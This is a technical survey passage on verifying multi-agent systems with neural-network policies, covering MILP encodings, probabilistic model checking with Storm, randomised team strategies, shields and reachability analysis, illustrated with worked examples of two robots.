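Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, also use MILPs, to determine what outcomes agents with neural components can force. In each agent, a neural network interprets the surroundings, and a conventional program determines which actions are permitted. The network is fixed, but it does not select the actions as a reinforcement learning policy would, so the agent can choose any permitted action.

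The test case consists of two aircraft, each with its own collision-avoidance system of nine neural networks. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. Each system issues an advisory once per second, and a pilot who is not yet complying with it can choose between two accelerations. In every starting state, the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart in altitude and 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

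The researchers checked two statements about the situation after k seconds. One is that the first pilot can ensure a vertical separation of more than 100 feet, whatever the second pilot does. The other is that the second pilot cannot prevent this separation. The stronger statement requires the first pilot to commit first, to accelerations that work against everything the second pilot might do, while the weaker one lets the first pilot respond to the second pilot's choice at each step. Both statements concern only the moment after k seconds, so the aircraft may be too close before then.

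The method turns such a statement into a MILP by introducing a yes-or-no variable for each option an agent may choose and requiring exactly one to be "yes". Where the statement must hold for every option, the method makes a separate copy of the next state for each option and requires all the copies to satisfy the constraints. The solver then searches for a starting state that violates the statement. If there is none, the statement holds. The translation is sound and complete, although the solver works with a small numerical tolerance.

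The number of cases grows quickly with time. Two pilots with two options each have four joint choices every second, so there are 1,024 possible sequences over five seconds. Akintunde and colleagues tested four groups of starting states with k from 1 to 5 on a desktop computer. For two of the groups, their fastest procedure took less than ten seconds even for k = 5. For the other two, none of their three procedures finished within an hour for k = 4 or k = 5. The method can check a few seconds of flight for two aircraft, but five seconds is only a fifth of the time before they lose horizontal separation.

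The theoretical results also suggest that the problem is hard. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their upper bound is coNEXPTIME, a class of problems for which confirming a violation may require exponential time, even with the right hint about where to look. The exact difficulty between these bounds is open, and both bounds apply only to questions with a time limit.

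A positive answer also assumes quite capable pilots, because the definition of a strategy allows an agent to act differently in two situations that look the same to it. The analysis can therefore show that a suitable acceleration exists at every step without showing that the pilot has the information to identify it.

### Groups without a shared coin

Agents can also lack information about each other's random choices. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) illustrate why this matters with two robots that must move an object through a sliding door. At each step, an opponent opens either the left or the right side. If both robots push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, the object doesn't move and they try again. If they push towards different sides, it breaks.

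With a shared coin that the opponent cannot see, the robots can always choose the same side. They succeed with probability 1/2 at each step and never break the object, so they almost surely get it through. With separate coins, each step has a 1/4 chance of success, a 1/4 chance of a retry and a 1/2 chance of breaking the object. The probability of eventual success is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

Favouring one side does not help, because an opponent who knows the robots' strategy can open the other side more often. Brice and colleagues state that no strategy with separate coins guarantees more than 1/3. As with the pilots, the order of commitment matters. If the opponent had to fix its strategy first, the robots could agree on a side that it opens with positive probability and succeed almost surely.

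Most earlier logics for randomising groups assume a shared coin, sometimes without saying so. Brice and colleagues found that the definitions in some papers leave the agents independent while the proofs treat them as a single player. The verification program PRISM-games also treats a group as one player, so for the door it would calculate a probability of 1, even though separate robots can guarantee at most 1/3. Its answer is an upper limit on what independent robots can achieve, so using it as a guarantee for them would be unsound. The assumption can be realistic if the designers give the robots the same secret list of random numbers, which works as a shared coin.

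Brice and colleagues propose a logic, Individually Randomised ATL, in which each formula specifies whether the group shares its randomness. For the door, the logic can express two true statements, that the robots reach the goal almost surely with a shared coin and that they reach it with probability above 0.3 with separate coins.

Separate coins make these questions harder to answer. The threshold problem is to decide whether a group can guarantee reaching its goal with a probability above a given value. With separate coins it is NP-hard, even for games with three states and three players. The proof uses a game that resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects claim to know k points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the opponent chooses two positions on their list to check. Each suspect independently names a position and a point. The round is repeated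 until the named positions match the opponent's choice. The suspects then win if their answers are consistent and lose otherwise. If k such points exist, the suspects can win almost surely, and if not, their chance is at most 3/4. A program that could tell whether the chance can exceed 3/4 would therefore also determine whether k such points exist, which is known to be NP-hard.

Deciding whether a group can reach its goal almost surely is NP-complete with separate coins, meaning that it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. With a shared coin, it can be decided in polynomial time. In both cases, a group that can succeed can do so with strategies that depend only on the current state, which simplifies the search.

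Brice and colleagues tested their programs on games with explicitly listed states, such as robots crossing a grid in adversarial wind, not on trained policies or neural networks. Translating a whole game into one large formula failed to solve even small examples within ten minutes. A faster method solved the largest examples in that time, but it gives only a lower bound on the probability of success. Their program for almost-sure success handled games with more than 97,000 transitions.

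These results are about reaching a goal, and only some of them carry over to avoiding failure. Randomising does not help a group that must avoid failure with certainty, so this case reduces to the older theory. It is an open problem whether agents that randomise independently can keep the probability of failure below a given limit. Even a single player facing one opponent may need unlimited memory to guarantee any chance of avoiding failure forever. The difficulty lies in finding a strategy, so it disappears once every agent's policy is frozen. The remaining question is how likely the given policies are to fail, which is a PCTL question.

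## How is the probability of failure computed when the states can be listed?

Once every policy is fixed, only chance affects the outcome from a given starting state, so the probability of failure from that state is a single number. If the joint states are few enough to list, probabilistic model checking can calculate this number instead of estimating it from test runs. It combines the environment and the policies into a Markov chain and then solves a set of linear equations.

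### Building the chain

The analyst first describes the environment as a Markov decision process in which each action is a combination of all the agents' actions. A second program then adds the policies. It begins at the starting state and does the following in each joint state it reaches:

1. It works out what each agent observes there and passes this to the agent's policy.
2. It combines the actions that the policies return into one joint action.
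3. It looks up where that joint action can lead, and adds those joint states to its list.

The procedure ends when the list stops growing. It is the same forward computation of the reachable set as in the first section, except that it also records the probability of each transition. The result is the induced Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices between actions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes this workflow for Storm, a program that calculates the probability of a PCTL property on such a chain.

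The calculation uses only the actions that the policies return, so the type and size of a network affect only how long each query takes. However, the action must depend only on the current observation, so the hidden state of a recurrent policy would have to be added to the joint state.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained policies to Storm in this way. In one test, a single agent must avoid two obstacles on a slippery 10-by-10 grid. The full decision process has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain has 1 million states but only 29 million transitions, because it omits every action that the policy does not take. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and the calculation took less than four. The tool also handled an 11-by-11 grid but failed on a 12-by-12 grid,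 whose chain has nearly 3 million states.

### Two robots with unreliable motors

Suppose the gap between the two robots is always a whole number. As before, each robot tries to advance by 1 if the gap is 2 or more and stays still otherwise. Each attempted move fails with probability 0.1, independently of everything else, leaving the robot where it is. The robots collide if the gap reaches 0.

At gaps of 2 or more, both robots move with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, exactly one moves with probability 0.18, and neither moves with probability 0.01. Without the policies, each robot could go or stay, so the full model has four joint actions and eight transitions at each of these gaps. The induced chain keeps only the three transitions for "both go".

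Let p(g) be the probability that the robots ever collide from gap g. A collision has already happened at gap 0, so p(0) = 1. Both robots stop at gap 1, so p(1) = 0. For the other gaps, the probability is the average over what can happen next:

p(g) = 0.81 p(g − 2) + 0.18 p(g − 1) + 0.01 p(g)

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 0.99 gives the values in turn:

- p(2) = 0.81 / 0.99 = 0.818
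- p(3) = (0.18 × 0.818) / 0.99 = 0.149
- p(4) = (0.81 × 0.818 + 0.18 × 0.149) / 0.99 = 0.696
- p(5) = (0.81 × 0.149 + 0.18 × 0.696) / 0.99 = 0.248

Larger systems work the same way, with one equation for each joint state. The averaging rule doesn't determine p(1), because at gap 1 it reduces to p(1) = p(1). A model checker therefore first searches the chain for states from which no path leads to failure and sets their probabilities to 0.

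| Starting gap | Motors never fail | Each move fails with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | collision | 0.818 |
| 3 | safe | 0.149 |
| 4 | collision | 0.696 |
| 5 | safe | 0.248 |

With perfect motors, gap 5 is safe because the gap shrinks from 5 to 3 to 1 and the robots stop. If exactly one robot stalls at gap 5 because its motor fails to move it, the gap becomes 4, and two normal steps then end in a collision. Likewise, a single stall at gap 4 can prevent a collision. The equations have the solution p(g) = 0.45 + 0.55 × (−9/11)^g, so the probability of a collision alternates above and below 0.45 as the gap g grows, and gets closer to 0.45.

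An analysis that covers only which outcomes are possible would find that some runs from each of these four gaps end in a collision and others do not. It could not distinguish gap 3 from gap 2, although a collision is more than five times as likely from gap 2. If the operator can accept a collision probability of up to 0.2, only gap 3 qualifies.

The same equations can also give the probability of failure within a time limit. The program sets the probability to 0 everywhere except at gap 0, then applies the averaging rule once for each step. From gap 5, the probability of a collision is 0 within two steps, 0.236 within three and 0.248 within four, so nearly all collisions from that gap happen by the fourth step.

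Storm can also analyse the model without the policies and return the lowest and highest probabilities of failure that any policies could achieve. Comparing these bounds with the result for the trained policies shows how much of the risk comes from the policies. For the robots the bounds are 0 and 1, because both robots could stand still or both could keep driving, so all of the risk comes from the policies.

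### Agents that take turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checks agents that act one after another. The method stores whose turn it is as a number in the joint state. At each joint state, a wrapper reads this number and queries only that agent's policy, so the model checker can treat all the agents as a single policy.

Recording whose turn it is matters because the two robots never collide when they alternate, even if their motors are unreliable. Starting from a gap of 5, the chain has ten joint states, one for each combination of gap (1 to 5) and turn, and none is a collision.

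Gross applied the method to games with more than 100 agents, with a time limit of 24 hours, and found that it scales better than checking the complete game. Turn-taking reduces the number of possible actions in each joint state because only one agent chooses at each step. With 100 agents that have two actions each, there are two possible actions in each joint state if the agents take turns, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ if they all act at once.

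### Machines, trains and philosophers

Agents that act at the same time are the subject of Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*. They trained cooperating agents by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the best one. Each agent had its own small network with two layers of 64 or 128 units. The three environments were:

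- **A job shop.** Four machines, each controlled by an agent, must finish two jobs within a budget while energy prices vary. A machine breaks down for one step with probability 0.1. The run ends in failure if two machines take the same job at once or an operation comes in the wrong order. The full model has about 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions.
- **A railway.** Three trains must reach their stations without colliding, and each has a 5% chance of a malfunction that stops it for a step. The full model has 217 states.
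- **The dining philosophers.** Three agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. The run ends in failure if two agents grab the same fork or one of them starves. The full model has 190 states.

| Environment | Property | Probability | States in the chain | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | All jobs are finished | 0.58 | 11,629 | 8,440 |
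| Job shop | Two machines take the same job | 0.22 | 11,479 | 6,432 |
| Job shop | An operation comes in the wrong order | 0.25 | 11,711 | 8,162 |
| Job shop | The budget runs out | 0.004 | 9,241 | 5,065 |
| Railway | All trains arrive | 0.99 | 11 | 7 |
| Railway | A train is delayed | 0.0975 | 10 | 6 |
| Railway | Trains crash | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Railway | Train 2 arrives before train 1 | 0.99 | 8 | 4 |
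| Philosophers | A fork collision or starvation | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes on the full job shop model. The trained agents reach only about one in 900 of its states, but the calculation still took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per property. The job shop agents perform poorly, though Gross and colleagues say they were demonstrating the method rather than aiming for the best performance. The trains arrive with probability 0.99, which Storm found to be the highest any policies could achieve. The probability of a delay, 0.0975, equals 1 − 0.95², the chance that at least one of two independent 5% malfunctions occurs.

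The order in which trains arrive is the kind of property that Gross and colleagues say a reward cannot measure. Questions about order or history can also take more computation to answer, because the joint state may have to record what has already happened. Marzari and colleagues note that, for properties in linear temporal logic, adding this record can make the model exponentially larger.

The method of Gross and colleagues simplifies policies that choose at random by always taking their most likely action. This makes no difference for their own agents, but it can reverse the result for others. Suppose the two robots at the doorway from the previous section each go with probability 0.6 and wait with probability 0.4. They eventually get past each other with probability 1. Under the simplification, both go at every step, so the calculated probability of getting through is 0. *Probabilistic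 Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method for policies that choose at random.

### Attacked observations and imperfect repairs

Gross and colleagues also used the chain to study attacks on what the agents observe. Their attack uses a network's weights to calculate which direction to shift each number in the observation to mislead the network most, then shifts each number by 0.1. The defence is a denoiser, a second network placed in front of each policy and trained to restore the original observation. Both are easy to include when building the chain. At each joint state, the program alters the observation, passes it through the denoiser, and then queries the policy.

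| Failure | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Job shop: two machines take the same job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Job shop: budget runs out | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Railway: not all trains arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Philosophers: fork collision or starvation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

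The denoisers removed the effect of the attack in the job shop and on the railway. For the philosophers, adding the denoisers raised the probability of failure from 0 to 1, even without an attack. A denoiser can make mistakes on clean observations, and when three agents share forks, a few wrong actions are enough to cause failure. Checking the same policies without the denoisers would still have given a probability of 0, so the chain has to include everything between the environment and the agents' actions.

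The figures under attack hold only for this attack. A different attack of the same size might do more harm, so 0.26 is not an upper limit on the probability that two machines take the same job when their observations are off by up to 0.1. Finding that limit would require leaving the attacker's choice open in the model and calculating the worst case.

### The number of joint states

Gross and colleagues added philosophers to see how many agents their method could handle. Checking the full model failed at 11 agents. Their method worked with up to 18, but at 19 the description of the environment was too large for the program to read. With two actions per agent, 18 agents have 262,144 joint actions in every state, and the implementation queries the policies once for each joint action, even though the chain keeps only one. Part of the limit therefore comes from how the tool works rather than the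 size of the chain. Gross and colleagues expect a better construction procedure to allow more agents.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents with separate policies never have to consider joint actions during training. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Verification has to cover both joint actions and joint states, so developers can train teams that are much too large to check.

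The list of states can be too long even when it records only positions. The 10-by-10 grid above has a million states, which equals 100³, the number of ways to place one agent and two obstacles on 100 cells. A fourth object would raise this to 100 million, about 33 times the number in the chain on which the tool failed.

### Checking a simplified environment first

One way to reduce the number of states is to merge many of them into one. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) does this for three agents that collect six flags in a building and then go to a goal area. Cameras guard some of the passages. Depending on the passage, a camera catches an agent with probability 0.15 to 0.21 if the agent crosses in full view, and 0.05 to 0.07 if it stays hidden. The environment has about 15,000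 states with one agent and about 820 million with three.

Their simplified environment, or abstraction, ignores exact positions and keeps only facts that matter to the requirements, such as which flags have gone and who has been caught. Each action is a whole manoeuvre instead of a single step, and the next manoeuvres begin only when all three agents have finished their current ones. Since nobody knows in advance how well the agents will hide, the researchers built two versions. They check safety with a pessimistic version, in which every crossing is in full view, and performance with an optimistic one, in which every crossing is hidden.

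They generated 1,000 joint plans for the simplified environment and checked each with Storm. Only one met all the requirements, and they then trained deep Q-learning agents in the detailed environment to carry it out.

The researchers trained the agents with a shield, a program that monitors the agents' actions and blocks unsafe ones. This shield blocked any action that departed from the plan, left the agent where it was and gave it a penalty of 1 point. The researchers switched the shield off for the later tests. For comparison, they also trained agents without a shield, ending each episode as soon as an agent departed from the plan.

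| Measure | Requirement | Storm's value for the plan | Tests after training with the shield | Tests after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is caught | below 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 is caught | below 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Agent 3 is caught | below 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| All three reach the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.829 |

The shield made little difference to the trained agents but a large difference to their behavior during training, where it reduced the share of episodes that reached an unsafe state from 61% to zero. "Unsafe" here means a departure from the plan, not a capture, so the 61% cannot be compared with the capture rates in the table. In a separate test with agents that acted at random, the cameras caught each agent in 46% to 52% of runs without the shield. With the shield, they never caught the first agent and caught the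 other two in 10% and 7% of runs.

Storm checked the plan, not the networks. While the shield is on, it forces the agents to keep to the plan, so Storm's result applies to what they do. Once the shield is off, the result applies only as far as the networks have learned to follow the plan. The evidence that they have learned this is statistical and comes from five training runs, with 10,000 test runs for each final policy. Agent 3 was caught in 5% of the test runs and reached the goal in 87%, so in roughly 7% it did neither. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the agents had too little practice with situations where a teammate has been caught.

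Agents trained without the plan also met the safety requirements, but mainly because they did not try to collect all the flags, and the second agent never reached the goal. The plan was useful because it had to satisfy both kinds of requirements.

### What a simplified model must preserve

Merging states is safe only if the merged states behave alike in every way that matters to the question. Suppose an analyst merged the gaps from 2 to 5 in the two-robot chain into a single state called "approaching". The robots collide in the next step with probability 0.81 from gap 2, but they cannot collide in the next step from gap 5. An average of the two probabilities would depend on how often each gap occurs and would be wrong for both gaps.

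El Mqirmi and colleagues use a condition called stutter bisimulation to decide which states may share a group. States in the same group must satisfy two requirements:

- The same basic facts hold in all of them, such as who has been caught.
- Whatever one state's joint actions can do, a manoeuvre from any other state in the group can match, reaching each of the other groups with the same probability and without passing through further groups on the way.

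Their algorithm starts by grouping all states in which the same facts hold. It splits a group whenever it finds a state that cannot match another in that group, and stops when no more splits are necessary. They prove that the simplified model satisfies exactly the same PCTL formulas as the original, provided that the formulas do not mention the next step or a number of steps. One manoeuvre may stand for many real steps, so the simplified model cannot be used to answer questions such as "is agent 2 caught within ten steps?".

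Their shield uses a looser condition because the strict one would force the agents to finish their manoeuvres at the same moment. The looser condition preserves formulas about a single agent and formulas stating that something eventually happens. It does not in general preserve statements about the order of events involving several agents, such as "agent 1 is not caught until agent 2 reaches the goal". A result about the order of arrival, like the one for the trains, might therefore not carry over.

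If the merged states do not behave alike, a model checker can still calculate limits on the probability of failure. For the merged robots, it would assume that the true gap within "approaching" may take the most or the least favourable value at every step. The probability of a collision then lies between 0 and 0.818. This range is correct for every gap from 2 to 5, but it gives little information about gap 3, where the true probability is 0.149. The COOL-MC tool of Gross and colleagues calculates similar limits for a taxi whose policy cannot read its fuel level exactly. For each group of fuel levels, it allows every action the policy would take at any level in the group, then finds the best and worst cases. The limits were closer together when the groups were smaller.

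### When the transition probabilities are wrong

Every probability in this section is exact only for the model. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, point out that a model's transitions and their probabilities are assumptions, which may be wrong or may be violated by an attacker who takes control of part of the system. They developed methods that search for the worst change of a given size to the model and for the largest change under which a property still holds. They tested these methods on two randomised protocols and on agents in grid worlds.

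For the two robots, we can calculate this by solving the equations again with other failure rates. If each move fails with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, the chance of a collision from gap 5 falls from 0.248 to 0.157. If each move fails with probability 0.2, the chance rises to 0.321. For an operator who accepts a collision probability of up to 0.3, the original model's "yes" is still correct as long as the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.15.

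An error in the model's structure can matter more than an error in one of its numbers. Suppose both motors share a power supply, so that they always fail together, still in one step out of ten. The robots then either both move or both stay, so from gap 5 they can reach only gaps 3 and 1. The probability of a collision from gap 5 is 0 instead of 0.248, while from gap 4 it is 1 instead of 0.696. Testing each motor separately would give a failure rate of 0.1 in either case, so only a test that runs both motors at once could show which chain is correct.

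## How are reachable states computed through neural-network policies?

When robots can be at any position within a range, a program cannot list their joint states one by one, so it has to run the forward computation on whole sets of states. The networks make this hard because even a small one can map a simple range of observations to a complicated set of actions. Some methods calculate bounds on these actions quickly, but the bounds are too loose, while others represent the networks exactly and take much longer.

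### One step of the closed loop

Hosseini and colleagues divide each step of the closed loop into three parts. The environment has a state x, and each agent i has a hidden state hᵢ.

1. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which depends on x.
2. The agent's policy rᵢ turns the observation and the hidden state into an action and a new hidden state: rᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ) = (aᵢ, hᵢ′).
3. The environment moves to a new state x′, which can be any member of the set τ(x, a₁, …, aₛ), where s is the number of agents.

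The set τ allows for disturbances such as wind. The three parts form a step function e, which maps x and all the hidden states to every combination of them that can follow. The reachable sets of the first section are then R(t+1) = e(R(t)), where R(t) now includes the hidden states.

For the two robots on the line, x is the gap g, there are no hidden states, and e(g) = g − 2u(g).

The method requires that a finite number of linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", describe every part of the step. ReLU networks meet this condition because each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and applies ReLU, whose graph consists of two straight pieces. The laws of motion often do not meet it. For example, the tasks on which Hosseini and colleagues tested their method involve trigonometric functions. They replaced these with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results they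 call exact are exact for the approximated system.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses each curved function between an upper and a lower bound, so the computed set contains every true next state. A "safe" result therefore also holds for the original equations.

### Passing limits through a network

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, one operation at a time. To add two values, the program adds their lower limits and their upper limits. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the limits. A ReLU unit turns a negative limit into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once.

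Suppose the two robots start with a gap g between 3 and 3.4, and their policy is u(g) = ReLU(g − 1) − ReLU(g − 2). The first unit's output lies between 2 and 2.4, and the second's lies between 1 and 1.4. Subtracting these ranges gives a move between 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 and 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. The robot actually moves by exactly 1, because both units depend on the same gap and their outputs differ by 1 throughout this range.

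A refinement called linear bound propagation avoids this error by tracking formulas as well as numbers. Both units have positive inputs for all these gaps, so the formula for the move simplifies to (g − 1) − (g − 2) = 1. This gives the exact range for the gap after the first step, 1 to 1.4.

Hosseini and colleagues' method, bound propagation through time, repeatedly applies bound propagation to the whole step function. It starts with a box, which has one range for each coordinate of the environment and of the hidden states. Each step produces a new box that contains everything reachable from the old one. The method returns "true" if the final box satisfies the requirement and "unknown" otherwise.

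When a network has memory, the errors can accumulate. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a small recurrent network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1 at every step. The network stores one number, z, which starts at 0. At each step it adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to z, subtracts ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and replaces a negative result with 0. The task is to check whether z is at most 2 after two steps and after three.

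The network always subtracts at least as much as it adds, so z always stays at 0. But bound propagation bounds the two amounts separately, with the added amount as large as 1 and the subtracted amount as small as 0. Its upper limit on z therefore rises to 1, 2 and 3 over the first three steps. It confirms the requirement for the second step but returns "unknown" for the third.

The final comparison also needs care when the requirement concerns the distance between agents. The algorithm as printed tests two corners of the box, the one with all the lower limits and the one with all the upper limits. If the left robot is between positions 0 and 1 and the right robot is between 1.2 and 2.2, the gap is 1.2 at both corners. But the gap is only 0.2 when the left robot is at 1 and the right one is at 1.2, so a sound program has to test that corner too.

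### What intervals lose when agents move together

After their first step, the two robots are between 1 and 1.4 apart. At these gaps each robot moves by g − 1, which is between 0 and 0.4. A program that treats the gap and the two moves as independent intervals combines the smallest gap with the largest moves, and the largest gap with the smallest moves:

- smallest new gap: 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2
- largest new gap: 1.4 − 0 − 0 = 1.4

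Some of these gaps are below 0.5, so the program cannot rule out a collision. The actual new gap is g − 2(g − 1) = 2 − g, which lies between 0.6 and 1, so the robots are safe.

The gap of 0.2 is impossible because it requires both robots to advance by 0.4 from a gap of 1, and they advance that far only from a gap of 1.4. Tracking how just one robot's move depends on the gap would be enough here, because that move always reduces the gap to exactly 1, and the other robot's step of up to 0.4 then leaves at least 0.6.

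Sometimes agents stay safe because their actions are linked. Suppose two robots approach a crossing, and d measures how much closer robot A is than robot B. A advances by ReLU(d) and B advances by ReLU(−d), so one of them always waits. If d ranges from −1 to 1, the interval for each robot's advance is [0, 1], and the computed set includes states in which both enter the crossing. Agents that train together often learn to coordinate in this way, but a box bounds each agent's action separately, so it cannot represent that one agent's action rules out another's.

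The error can also grow with each step. If the program continues from gaps of 0.2 to 1.4, it computes gaps from −0.6 to 1.4 after the third step and from −1.4 to 1.4 after the fourth, although the real robots have stopped moving. *The FABRIC Strategy* calls this excess conservatism. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early methods that combined network analysis with existing tools for physical systems often had large errors of this kind. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) warns that such approximations can be too loose to certify safety.

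One remedy is to cut the set into smaller pieces. If the program divides the gaps from 1 to 1.4 into four pieces of width 0.1 and treats each separately, it pairs the largest moves only with the widest gaps. The lowest new gap then comes from the piece between 1.3 and 1.4 and is 1.3 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the program proves safety with the same crude arithmetic. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Two robots on a floor, each with a position and a velocity in two directions, have eight coordinates, and cutting each range into four gives 65,536 pieces.

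Another remedy is to calculate several steps at once, without forming a box after each one. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls this one-shot reachability when the calculation covers all the steps. Calculating steps together keeps the links between quantities at different times, but it requires solving one large problem instead of several small ones.

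### Encoding the networks exactly

An exact method gives a solver the equations of the closed loop instead of limits on each quantity. Hosseini and colleagues do this with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU units need special treatment. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives an encoding of y = ReLU(x) for an input x with known limits l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. It adds a binary variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

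y ≥ x

y ≥ 0

y ≤ x − l(1 − d)

y ≤ u·d

The two values of d correspond to the two straight pieces of ReLU. If d = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ x. Combined with the first, this gives y = x, which satisfies the second only if x ≥ 0. If d = 0, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Combined with the second, this gives y = 0, which satisfies the first only if x ≤ 0.

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, its network calculates a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Encoding this choice requires further binary variables, but the 2017 paper describes a way to use fewer of them. The program can leave a score out of the maximum if its upper limit is no higher than another score's lower limit.

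To cover several steps, Hosseini and colleagues copy all the variables for each step and add constraints that connect each copy to the previous one, a method they call recursive MILP. The solver computes the worst value of the quantity in the requirement, such as the smallest gap after two steps. If this value is acceptable, the requirement holds. If not, the solution is a counterexample that includes the starting state and every state along the way.

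The program represents disturbances as extra variables, and the solver searches for their worst values as well. Suppose each robot again moves between 90% and 110% of its intended step. For each robot and step, the program adds the actual move m and the constraints 0.9u ≤ m ≤ 1.1u. Robots that start between 3 and 3.4 apart are safe if they move exactly as intended, but with these errors a collision is possible. Starting at 3.4, both robots fall short by 10% in the first step and stop 1.6 apart. Each then intends to move 0.6 but overruns by 10% and moves 0.66, which leaves a gap of 0.28. If both robots overran in both steps instead, they would end 0.76 apart, so an analyst who tested only overruns would miss this collision.

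The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of combinations of the binary variables can double with each unit. A policy with 64 ReLU units that runs ten times can need 640 binary variables. Solvers rarely try all the combinations. They first solve a relaxed problem in which each d may take any value between 0 and 1, which is linear and quick to solve. If the relaxed answer proves the requirement, they can stop. Otherwise they pick one of the binary variables, treat d = 0 and d = 1 as separate cases, and repeat the process for each.

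The speed of this method depends on the limits l and u. For a unit whose input lies between −1 and 2, the relaxed constraints allow an output of up to 0.67 when the input is 0, although the correct output is 0. With limits of −10 and 20, the constraints would allow 6.67. A relaxation this loose proves little, so the solver has to split the problem into more cases. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes this encoding as compact and widely used but notes that its relaxation is often poor, which can make solvers slow.

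Even the best limits don't always make the relaxation tight. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) shows that the encoding is ideal for a unit with one input, but not for a unit with several. Its example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true output is 0, and the tightest possible convex relaxation allows only that value, but the encoding's relaxed constraints also allow 0.25.

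*The FABRIC Strategy* describes a compromise between the exact method and boxes. At each step, a MILP finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate separately, and these bounds form a box for the next step. This keeps the links between actions within a step, but the box discards them before the next one.

### Removing binary variables before the solver starts

Many units do not need a binary variable, because their input never changes sign within the set under analysis. If the input's lower bound l is at least 0, the program can replace the unit with y = x. If the upper bound u is at most 0, the output is always 0. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) calls such units stable.

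Hosseini and colleagues therefore run bound propagation first and use the limits to simplify the MILP, a technique they call adaptive splitting. Limits that are too loose to prove the requirement can still show that a unit is stable. In their recurrent example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) becomes x₁ + x₂. The first step then changes z by −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and by −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Neither amount is positive, so z stays at 0, and the same argument applies to every later step. The requirement therefore holds at the third step, where bound propagation alone could not confirm it.

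For the two robots, each policy has two ReLU units and runs twice, so the full encoding has eight binary variables. With starting gaps from 3 to 3.4 and exact wheels, linear bound propagation removes all eight. In the first step, every unit is active. In the second, the gap g is between 1 and 1.4, so ReLU(g − 1) is active and ReLU(g − 2) is always 0. The final gap is therefore 4 minus the starting gap, and the solver obtains its exact range, 0.6 to 1.

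Plain intervals would put the first move between 0.6 and 1.4, and so the gap between 0.2 and 2.2. Neither unit is stable over that range, so all four binary variables of the second step would remain. The final answer would still be exact, but the solver would have more cases to check. With the unreliable wheels, the gap may be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6, so a robot may or may not move. Even exact limits therefore leave two binary variables in the second step, one for each robot.

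### Run times on trained policies

Hosseini and colleagues measured run times for a limited number of steps on two tasks, both using recurrent policies trained by deep Q-learning. In the first task, Lunar Lander from the Gymnasium library, a single agent must land a spacecraft in unpredictable wind. At each step it fires one of three engines or does nothing. Its policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units each.

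For each step from 1 to 10, the researchers checked whether the lander's tilt at that step stays below 6, 9 and 18 degrees. They compared their combined method with two earlier ones. RNSVerify, a 2019 tool by Akintunde and colleagues, unrolls the recurrent network into one long network without memory. A 2023 method by Hosseini and Lomuscio encodes the recurrent network directly as a MILP. The researchers' version of this method is the same as recursive MILP without bound propagation, so the comparison also shows how much the bounds help. The table gives the run times in seconds for an angle of 9 degrees.

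| Step checked | RNSVerify | MILP alone | MILP with bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
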